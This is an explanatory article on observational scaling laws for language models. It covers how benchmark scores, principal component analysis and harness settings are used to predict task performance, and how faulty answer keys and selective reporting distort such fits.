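# Observational scaling laws: predicting what language models can do from public benchmark scores

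## What an observational scaling law is and what it predicts

An observational scaling law is a formula that predicts how well language models will perform on a task from their scores on common benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. To build the formula, an analyst uses existing models instead of training new ones. They collect benchmark scores for dozens of models from different developers, run those models on the task of interest (the target task), and fit a curve that relates the benchmark scores to performance on the target task.

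Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) named the method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and applied it to nearly 100 public models. They used it to predict how models perform on tasks that small models fail and larger ones seem to master suddenly, and how well models work as agents, which take many actions in a row. They also used it to estimate the benefit of prompting techniques such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The method is called "observational" because it starts from scores that anyone can look up or measure. Older scaling laws start from the resources used in training, which outsiders often do not know.

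### Compute scaling laws and their limits

The older laws rest on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is the figure that Ruan and colleagues use for Meta's Llama-2 7B. Llama-2 also comes in sizes of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models of different sizes that one developer built with the same training recipe form a model family.

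Within a family, error falls with compute in a regular way. The error E is often the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text, and the relation is a power law:

log(E) ≈ β · log(C) + α

This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If β were −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the error by about 0.79, regardless of the starting model's size. The analyst extends the line to predict the error of a larger model in the same family.

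Task scores need a different curve, because a score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100%. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which runs in an S-shape from a floor to a ceiling. For a score Q between 0 and 1 it has the form

log(Q / (1 − Q)) ≈ β · log(C) + α

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies those odds by the same factor. If that factor is 3, a model with 10% accuracy improves to 25%, one at 50% improves to 75%, and one at 90% improves only to about 96%. Steady gains in log-odds therefore raise accuracy slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

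Few researchers can fit such a law themselves, because training a whole family costs more than most can afford and published families usually offer only three to five sizes. The values of α and β also differ between families and between benchmarks, so a fit to Llama-2 must estimate two unknowns from three models, and its predictions apply only to larger models with the Llama-2 recipe. Ruan and colleagues add that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth but steep S-curve can look like a sudden jump in ability. Developers of proprietary models such as GPT-4 have not even published the training compute that a fit requires.

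Plotting all the families together against raw compute works badly, because families differ widely in what they get out of each operation. If one family needs 10²³ FLOP to reach 50% on a task and another, with better training data, needs 10²², a single curve fitted to both runs between them and is wrong about each. If the more efficient families are also the larger ones, the curve is too steep, and anyone who extends it credits compute with gains that came from better data. The count of operations can also be misleading. In a comparison by Ruan and colleagues, Phi, a family of small models whose training data included synthetic text, looked far more efficient than the rest. They think the count probably omits the compute used to generate that text.

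### The hypothesis of shared capabilities

Ruan and colleagues propose that language models from all families share a few underlying capabilities, such as understanding language, reasoning and writing code, and that a model's score on any task depends on how strong the model is in each. Families differ only in how efficiently their training turns compute into these capabilities.

This splits the compute scaling law into two links. The link from compute to capabilities has its own slope and starting point in each model family. The link from capabilities to the task score is the same for all models, so an analyst can fit it to every available model at once. Capabilities cannot be measured directly, so the analyst estimates them from common benchmarks (the base benchmarks), using a few weighted sums of their scores, known as principal components, as capability scores. The analysis can then include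 models whose compute is unknown, such as GPT-4.

The hypothesis could be false for a given task. If models from two families had equal capability scores but persistently different results on the target task, a single curve relating capability to task performance could not fit both families. Contamination can cause this. When questions from a base benchmark have leaked into a model's training data, its capability score is too high, and so is the prediction for the target task. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions leave out contamination and that models within one family may differ in efficiency.

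### Earlier work

The curve and the pooling of families both predate the 2024 paper. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used the GPT-3 paper's published results for eight model sizes to project how larger models would score. All eight had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which was an inefficient use of compute, so Finnveden plotted the scores against loss instead of model size. Finnveden rescaled each score so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the maximum, then fitted straight lines and S-curves. Most of the eleven task categories, from translation to reading comprehension, improved at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat at first and then rose fast.

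In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen pooled 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and found scores on whole benchmarks fairly predictable. He estimated each model's loss from its size and amount of data, then calculated how much compute a model with the best balance of the two would need to reach that loss. He used this figure instead of raw compute. It corrects for a poor balance between size and data but not for data quality, because two models with the same size and amount of data get the same value.

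The third ingredient is the finding that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. It came from researchers who treated models somewhat like people taking an intelligence test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews two such studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a single general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variance in scores. Because of these correlations, a small number of capability scores can summarize a long list of benchmark results.

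Kearns doubts that these factors measure abilities. Larger models do better on almost everything, so the common factor may be little more than a proxy for size. The evidence is mixed. Parameter count explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, but the most important factor in Burnell and colleagues' analysis had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. The objection matters less for prediction, since Ruan and colleagues openly use their capability scores as a substitute for scale that works across model families. It matters more for claims that a model has a certain level of "reasoning".

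### Three kinds of prediction

In this field, "predict" can refer to three different tasks, and a method that does one well may be of little use for another.

An analyst can use an observational scaling law to predict how an existing model would score on a new task without running it there. The analyst runs other models on the task, fits the curve to their results, and uses it to predict the untested model's score from that model's capability scores. This is interpolation as long as the model's capabilities fall within the range of the models in the fit.

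Predicting a stronger model from weaker ones is harder, because the analyst must extend the curve into a range where it has no data. Most of the tests by Ruan and colleagues did this. In their standard set-up, they fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 models with more. For agent tasks, where many of the models were proprietary and their compute was unknown, they held back the top 10% of performers, including GPT-4. However, all the stronger models already existed, and the researchers entered their actual benchmark scores into the formula, so they tested only whether the upper part of the curve was right.

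A model that does not exist yet has no benchmark scores, so an analyst who wants to predict its score on a task must first forecast its capability scores. The forecast might come from a trend over time, or from a planned amount of compute and a guess at the efficiency of the recipe. Any error in that forecast carries over into the predicted task score. An observational scaling law does not include time, so a benchmark builder can use it to predict the score of a model with given capabilities, but not when a developer will release one.

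Ruan and colleagues address the first two jobs but not forecasting. Their plots show capability in "Llama-2 FLOPs", the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match the model in question, which can be mistaken for the compute actually spent. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is a good safeguard against adjusting a formula to results already known, but it isn't forecasting, because the inputs were the new models' own benchmark scores, which became available only with the models. In July 2024 the researchers clarified in the paper that the predictions are based on standard benchmark scores and not on training compute.

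### Methods that train a series of small models

A developer planning a large model may be using a new recipe that no public model shares, and wants a prediction before paying for the full run. The usual approach is to train a series of small models with the same recipe and extrapolate. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the accuracy of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones. They first predicted the large models' loss on the correct answers for each task, then used that loss to predict accuracy. The predictions were within about 2 points on four tasks. On four others the average error was 6.9 points, and for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the predictions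 were more than 10 points too low.

Papers from 2025 reach different conclusions about how far such methods can go. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 training experiments at Apple and predicted accuracy directly from compute, without predicting loss first. Their direct law had an average relative error of about 2%, compared with more than 6% for two-step methods. Errors varied across the twelve benchmarks they reported separately, and the error on LBPP, a programming test, was 13%. They also extrapolated to runs at most 6.7 times larger than those in the fit, whereas the larger target of Bhagia and colleagues took roughly 200 times the compute of their biggest small model. Each fitted law holds for only one mixture of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on general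 web text alone, scores on code and mathematics dropped to around chance.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more sceptical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). Small changes in set-up, such as the number of answer choices, could alter the shape of the trend. They studied predictions from loss, so their results don't measure how often observational scaling laws fail, but their advice to check each task before trusting a curve applies to those laws too.

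Small models also score near zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving the models hints of varying strength, so that differences between them show up even when all of them fail unaided. Another solution is to use public models, because some of them are strong enough to score higher. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from public training checkpoints to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points against 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. An observational scaling law also relies on models that others have already trained, but it gives no control over how they were trained, so a developer who must choose between two data mixtures still has to do some training.

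## Gathering the models and their scores

An observational scaling law starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each base benchmark. Other columns hold scores on the target task and, where the analyst can find or estimate it, training compute. Every later step assumes that differences within a column reflect differences between models. If one model was tested with tools and another without them, the effect of the tools will appear in the fitted curve as a difference in ability.

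The tables that Ruan and colleagues published are a good example to follow. The main one covers 77 base models from 21 families. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers train it further on instructions and answers to make an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot. Training compute for the 77 models ranges from about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Pythia 70M to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Llama-3 70B, nearly 50,000 times as much. The models also differ in their training data. StarCoder trained on code, for example, and BLOOM on many languages. Without that variety, readers could not tell from the table whether programming skill and common sense can vary separately.

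The eight base benchmarks are MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and XWinograd (several languages). Most of the scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested open models with one fixed procedure. The HumanEval scores came from EvalPlus, a similar leaderboard for code. When a leaderboard had no score for a model, the researchers tested it themselves under the same protocol, mostly with the evaluation library LM Eval Harness.

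### Base models or instruction-tuned models

Base models are easier to compare than instruction-tuned ones, because instruction tuning adds a second training recipe. Mixing the two kinds would add score differences unrelated to scale. In Ruan and colleagues' tables, the chat version of Llama-2 7B scores 46% on TruthfulQA, against 39% for the base model, but slightly lower than it on HumanEval.

Agent benchmarks test models that follow instructions, and developers offer models such as GPT-4 and Claude only in instruction-tuned form. Ruan and colleagues therefore made a separate table of 27 instruction-tuned models for their agent predictions.

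Evaluation libraries often score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, but the researchers couldn't get these probabilities for the proprietary GPT and Claude models. They used the developers' official scores instead, except on HumanEval, which they could run themselves. As a result, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 have identical scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande and TruthfulQA, and differ only on HumanEval (90% and 87%). Repeated scores like these usually mean that one published number was used for two models, so the two rows should count as little more than one observation.

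### Benchmarks that still separate models

A benchmark tells the analyst nothing about models that all score near chance or near the maximum. Four rows from the table of Ruan and colleagues show how the useful range varies:

| Base model | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 25% | 27% | 48% | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 26% | 70% | 33% | 12% |
| Llama-2 70B | 70% | 87% | 45% | 30% |
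| Llama-3 70B | 79% | 88% | 46% | 52% |

Both Pythia models score near chance on MMLU, which offers four answers to each question, but HellaSwag separates them by 43 points. At the top of the range, the two Llama models score almost the same on HellaSwag but 22 points apart on HumanEval. A mixture of easy and hard benchmarks therefore covers a wider range of capability than any single benchmark. The larger Pythia model does worse than the smaller one on TruthfulQA, so a high score there is weak evidence of general capability.

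The same check removes many familiar benchmarks from a table of the newest models. On two Epoch AI pages that compare models, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5 Pro*, the best scores are 97% on the science test GPQA Diamond, 96% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. These benchmarks can still rank older models. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2. New benchmarks can instead be too hard. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 unsolved mathematical problems. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, solved 3% and the others solved none, so the results can't be used to rank the other four.

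A base benchmark should also not contain the target task. When Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on arithmetic or on GSM8K itself, they dropped GSM8K from the inputs because including it would have made the prediction trivial.

### Filling in missing scores

Less than 1% of the values in the main table were missing, or at most six cells out of 616. Ruan and colleagues first filled each empty cell with its column's average. They then computed the first principal component, which summarizes each model's row of scores as a single number, and replaced each filled-in value with a value calculated from that number. They repeated the computation and replacement until the values stopped changing, up to a limit of 1,000 rounds.

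Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on benchmark A and 10%, 30% and 50% on benchmark B. A fourth model scores 80% on A and has no score on B. The three known scores on B average 30%, so the procedure starts with 30% as its estimate of the missing score. The first round raises the estimate to 42%, the second raises it to 49%, and further rounds bring it towards 70%, the score that would put the fourth model on the same straight line as the other three.

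The method assumes that the model with the missing score has a typical pattern of scores across benchmarks. StarCoder 15.5B and GPT-Neo 1.3B have similar scores on HellaSwag (47% and 48%), but StarCoder gets 34% on HumanEval and GPT-Neo gets 4%. If StarCoder's HumanEval score were missing, an estimate from its other scores would probably be far too low. For a specialised model like StarCoder, it is safer to run the benchmark. When some models are set aside to test the predictions, the analyst should also fit the filling procedure without them, as Ruan and colleagues did, so that no information leaks from the test models into the fit. Tables with many gaps need a different method, which a later section describes.

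### Estimating training compute

An analyst can fit the curve without knowing the models' training compute, but needs it to sort models into weak and strong, to compare the result with a compute scaling law, and to express capability as equivalent compute, such as Llama-2 FLOPs. Ruan and colleagues estimated training compute as 6 × N × D wherever they could find both the parameter count (N) and the training token count (D). They left the compute cell blank for Mistral and Mixtral.

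CodeLlama 7B began as Llama-2 7B, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and then trained on about 0.52 trillion more. Ruan and colleagues applied the formula to the combined tokens, which gives 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting only the later stage would have given about a fifth of that. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters used for each token, not the total. The researchers ignored the data used to tune models because they assumed it was a small fraction of the whole. That assumption is less safe for recent reasoning models with long additional training.

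If the developer discloses neither N nor D, an outsider can sometimes estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that peak, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the share could be from 30% to 50%, the estimate ranges from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This uncertainty is small in a table that spans almost five orders of magnitude, but too large to rank two models with similar compute. Epoch AI publishes a table of models with one column for training compute and another for confidence. An analyst using these estimates should keep the confidence column and check that the conclusions hold without the low-confidence rows.

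### Harness effects

A benchmark score describes a model together with its harness, which is the prompts, tools and software used to run it on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme case from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day the model was released.

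The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. The model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the models' hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Reasoning effort was set to "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one. With both at "max", the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

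In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranges from 17.5% at "low" effort to 62.7% at "max", so each row of the table needs both a model and a setting.

Both of Astra's headline scores are valid, but they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its own developer's software. An analyst can use either for a column but should not mix them. News reports mixed them when they compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison as the other reports.

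A fixed correction would not repair a column that mixes scores from different settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compression raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, a gain of 25 points, or 1.4 on the logistic curve's log-odds scale. Astra's gain at "max" was 36 points, or 3.7 in log-odds. The two comparisons used different sets of games, so they don't show exactly how much the models' gains differ, but they give no reason to expect the same adjustment to work for every model.

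Smaller effects occur on ordinary benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises tests by Epoch AI in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The company that hosts an open model can matter even more. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others, partly because of truncated answers and lower token limits than advertised.

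Running every model oneself does not guarantee sound data, so it is sensible to rerun a model with a well-established score first and look for cut-off or empty answers if the result is far from that score. The harness version also belongs in the table. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a major upgrade in February 2026 improved scores significantly, so earlier and later results from the same evaluator are not comparable. Epoch also omitted 16 tasks that did not run reliably, but this made almost no difference. It would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

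### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Some errors are in the benchmark itself. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description had not requested.

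OpenAI chose the tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, which is still more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and anyone fitting a curve with a ceiling of 100% would mistake the plateau for a limit of the models. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which raises the separate problem of leaked solutions.

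FrontierMath had more errors than its makers first thought. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate that 7% of the problems were wrong. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. As a result, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 that June, together 42% of the set, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

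The correction changed the models' scores unevenly. On the original version of the hardest tier, GPT-5.2 scored 17%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. On the corrected version, Epoch AI lists 32% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for GPT-5 Pro, so the gap grew from 4 points to 12. Removing problems cannot explain all of GPT-5.2's gain, because it had solved about 8 of the 48 private problems, and 8 of the remaining 41 would be only 20%. The rest must come from corrected problems or from differences between runs. Runs can differ noticeably on so small a set. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on the original version, but eight different problems in total.

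Wrong answer keys distort the scores of strong models most, since a weak model would have failed those problems anyway. An analyst should suspect wrong keys when several strong models level off at a similar score below 100%, especially if they give the same "wrong" answer. After a benchmark is corrected, every model's score on that benchmark has to come from the new version.

### Selective reporting

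Developers choose which results to publish and how to run the tests. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for its o3-mini model, while Epoch's test gave 11%. As quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation per question or a different set of problems. Because any of these could explain the gap, OpenAI's score could not be treated as comparable with Epoch's other results.

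Omitted results are harder to notice. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that announcements of solved mathematical problems leave out the failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Their remedy is to choose the problems in advance, give every model the same harness and a budget of $300 per problem, and report every result. Selective reporting also makes it harder to fill gaps in a table of benchmark scores. If a developer left out a score because it was poor, an estimate based on the model's better results will be too high. One warning sign is that a developer reported a benchmark for its earlier models but not for its latest.

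### Public sources after the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard has since closed. The most similar public source of comparable scores is now Epoch AI's benchmarking hub, which tracks 242 models, including proprietary ones. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It combines its own runs with results from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Its own runs and the independent leaderboards include poor results as well as good ones, which limits the effect of cherry-picking. The hub is less uniform than the old leaderboard and has many more gaps, so an analyst should filter the scores by source and version before fitting anything.

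LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that Epoch offers the data for download under a licence that permits reuse with credit. Epoch's original files are preferable to that page's ranking, which is compiled from several sources and puts a score from April 2026, with no harness recorded, in the same list as scores on the corrected problems that Epoch released in June.

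## Reducing many scores to a few capability scores

Scores on the eight base benchmarks are highly correlated, so a few dozen models are too few to estimate reliably how much weight each score should get in the fitted curve. Ruan and colleagues therefore replace the eight scores with three capability scores, which they calculate by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising correlated measurements.

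### Principal component analysis step by step

PCA centres the scores, finds the weights and then projects each model's scores onto them. The example below uses rounded scores for four models from Ruan and colleagues' table.

| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | MMLU, centred | HumanEval, centred | PC-1 | PC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 31 | 12 | −22 | −20 | −29 | −7 |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 32 | 34 | −21 | +2 | −17 | +12 |
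| Llama-2 70B | 70 | 30 | +17 | −2 | +14 | −10 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79 | 52 | +26 | +20 | +32 | +5 |

To centre the scores, the analyst subtracts each benchmark's average, which is 53 for MMLU and 32 for HumanEval. A centred score shows how far a model is above or below the group's average.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the centred scores, and PC-1 is the one that spreads the models out the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights alone would increase the spread. Spread is usually measured by squaring each model's result and adding up the squares. Putting all the weight on MMLU gives a spread of 1,890, putting it all on HumanEval gives 808, and equal weights of 0.71 give 2,233. The best weights are 0.87 for MMLU and 0.49 for HumanEval, which give 2,385. PC-1 therefore captures 88% of the two benchmarks' total spread of 2,698. The weights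 of PC-2 must be at right angles to those of PC-1, which means that if you multiply each benchmark's two weights together, the products add up to zero. With two benchmarks, the PC-2 weights must be −0.49 for MMLU and 0.87 for HumanEval, and PC-2 captures the other 12%.

To project a model, the analyst multiplies its centred scores by the weights and adds the results. Llama-3 70B gets 0.87 × 26 + 0.49 × 20, or about 32, on PC-1. For the whole table, the calculation is

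S = γB

where B contains the centred scores, with one row for each benchmark and one column for each model, γ contains the weights, with one row for each component, and S contains the capability scores. With 77 models, eight benchmarks and three components, γ has 3 rows and 8 columns, and S has 3 rows and 77 columns. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so analysts usually choose the one that gives better models higher scores.

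An analyst can score a model outside the fit using the averages and weights already found. Llama-2 7B, with 44% on MMLU and 13% on HumanEval, gets −17 on PC-1, the same as StarCoder. On PC-2 it gets −12, while StarCoder gets +12. PC-1 alone therefore doesn't distinguish Llama-2 7B, a general model, from StarCoder, a programming model.

Ruan and colleagues centred the scores but did not rescale them, since all the benchmarks run from 0 to 1. A benchmark on which models differ widely therefore has more influence. In their table, HellaSwag scores range from 27% to 89%, but TruthfulQA scores only from about 32% to 60%. Many analysts also divide each column by its standard deviation, which gives every benchmark the same spread. Doing so in the example above would change both PC-1 weights to 0.71. Either choice is defensible, but rescaling gives more weight to benchmarks whose small differences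 are mostly noise.

### Three components in the base-model table

In the full table of base models, PC-1 explains nearly 80% of the variation and the first three components explain about 97%. For the instruction-tuned models, three components explain slightly more, 98.6%. Ruan and colleagues describe PC-1 as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. They call PC-2 reasoning because it emphasises mathematics and code, and they call PC-3 programming.

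The names of the later components can be misleading. When all the weights of PC-1 are positive, every other component must have at least one negative weight to be at right angles to it. A high score on PC-2 therefore means that a model is stronger in some subjects than in others, not that it is strong overall. In the four-model example, StarCoder scores 12 on PC-2 and Llama-3 70B scores 5, although Llama-3 70B solves far more of HumanEval's programming tasks.

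The content of a component can also change when the table of scores changes. For three-digit subtraction, Ruan and colleagues dropped GSM8K and fitted the weights to a smaller set of weak models. Their published formula for this task depends mainly on PC-3, which has a weight of 39.6, compared with 6.0 for PC-1 and 8.7 for PC-2. When the formula is written in terms of the benchmarks, the largest weights are 34.3 for XWinograd, the multilingual common-sense test, and 20.4 for HumanEval. PC-3 in that fit is therefore mostly XWinograd, and "programming" would be the wrong name for it.

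Within model families trained with one recipe, PC-1 rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) above 0.9. This supports the method's assumed link from compute to capabilities. The evidence is stronger for BLOOM, which has five sizes in the table, than for Llama-2, which has three, because a straight line fits three points easily. PC-2 and PC-3 also tend to follow compute, but less closely.

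PC-1 also keeps rising across at least five orders of magnitude of compute. No single benchmark in the table covers that range.

### Other counts of dimensions

Other researchers have found different numbers of capability scores, often using factor analysis, a related method that assumes each benchmark score has a part due to shared factors and a part specific to that test. The factors are used to explain only the shared part. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, applied factor analysis to the Open LLM Leaderboard. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), applied it to HELM, a broad collection of language tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* instead uses PCA on newer benchmarks.

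| Analysis | Models | Tests | Dimensions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 benchmarks | 3 | about 97% |
| Ilić | 1,232 open models | 22 subtests | 1 | 85% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 34 HELM tasks | 3 | 82% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 or later | 1, and a borderline second | about half, by the first |

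Ilić found a single factor partly because of the tests he chose. He removed subtests that were too hard for most models, and 19 of the 22 that remained were subjects from MMLU. None required the model to write code or work out a mathematical answer in full. A second factor would have raised the share of variation explained only from 85.4% to 87%, and it depended mainly on TruthfulQA. Ilić had expected to find several distinct abilities beneath the general one but did not. He also drew random pairs of non-overlapping sets of ten subtests, and the general factors from the two sets correlated at 0.99. But most of those draws compared MMLU subjects with other MMLU subjects. Better evidence for a single factor comes from GLUE, an older collection of language tests, where one factor again explained 85% of the variation across 88 models.

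Burnell and colleagues also found three dimensions, but not the same three as Ruan and colleagues. According to Kearns, they named their factors language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Factors, unlike principal components, can be correlated, and comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning. Their factor model fitted the data worse than social scientists normally accept, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. The two studies' agreement on three dimensions is therefore weak evidence that language models have three abilities.

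In Epoch AI's data, PC-1 gives positive weights of similar size to a wide range of benchmarks, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. PC-2 gives positive weights to tests in which models operate a computer or do office work, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gives negative weights to video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). The five models with the highest PC-2 scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

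The Claudiness result is tentative because PC-2 was only slightly larger than a component that random data might produce. Epoch AI also filled the table's many gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. But the pattern matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents, which makes a chance result less likely.

All these percentages depend on the range of models included. Epoch AI cautions that correlations between benchmarks depend on which models took them, because general capability rises with training compute and release date. It also points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A table covering a long period therefore gives higher correlations. The figure of nearly 80% for PC-1 comes from models with widely differing compute, so it is weak evidence of how much of the difference between this year's leading models is general. To predict differences between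 those models, an analyst should repeat the PCA on strong models alone and see how much PC-1 still explains.

A large first component has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for predicting a target task, because in the contingent world a model's general score would be a poor predictor of its performance on a task that no developer had worked on. Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component slight evidence for the contingent world.

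### Whether PC-1 is more than model size

Kearns gives the most detailed criticism of using PCA for this purpose, in a master's thesis that compares it with factor analysis and his own model. He is concerned that general factors may only reflect model size. The same concern applies to PC-1, because PCA's first component is the direction in which scores vary most, so it will capture most of the effect of size.

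Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of multiple-choice tasks, such as sarcasm detection and logical deduction, on which no language model had beaten the average human when the tasks were selected. In one typical PCA of these scores, model size explained 53% of the variation in PC-1 (R² = 0.528), although size was not an input to the PCA.

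The link between model size and PC-1 is substantial, but it leaves nearly half of the variation in PC-1 unexplained. When Kearns removed the part of each subtask score that could be predicted from size, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models that do better than expected for their size on one subtask therefore still tend to do so on others.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of scale. In the four-model example, BLOOM has the lowest PC-1 score, even though it has 176 billion parameters, more than twice as many as either Llama model. Llama-3 8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2 7B, but it was trained on 7.5 times as many tokens and scores 66% on MMLU, compared with 44% for Llama-2 7B. Unlike parameter count, PC-1 reflects the benefits of more and better data.

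Kearns's second objection concerns measurement error. Factor analysis describes a model's scores as

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of scores, f holds the model's factor scores, L shows how strongly each factor affects each test, and e is the error specific to each test. Read as a model of this kind, PCA sets e to zero. Suppose that a strict answer format costs one model 10 points on HumanEval. With the weights in the four-model example, its PC-1 score falls by 4.9, even though it can program as well as before. Factor analysis can treat part of the loss as an error specific to HumanEval.

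The practical difference may be small for a general score. Ilić calculated his general factor with both methods, and the results correlated at 0.99. Dropping the later components also removes some of the noise. Specific errors matter more in a narrow component such as PC-3, where one benchmark may have most of the weight.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, keeps the error term and adds model size as an input. Each capability score consists of a part that size predicts and a remainder:

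f = w · log(n) + ε

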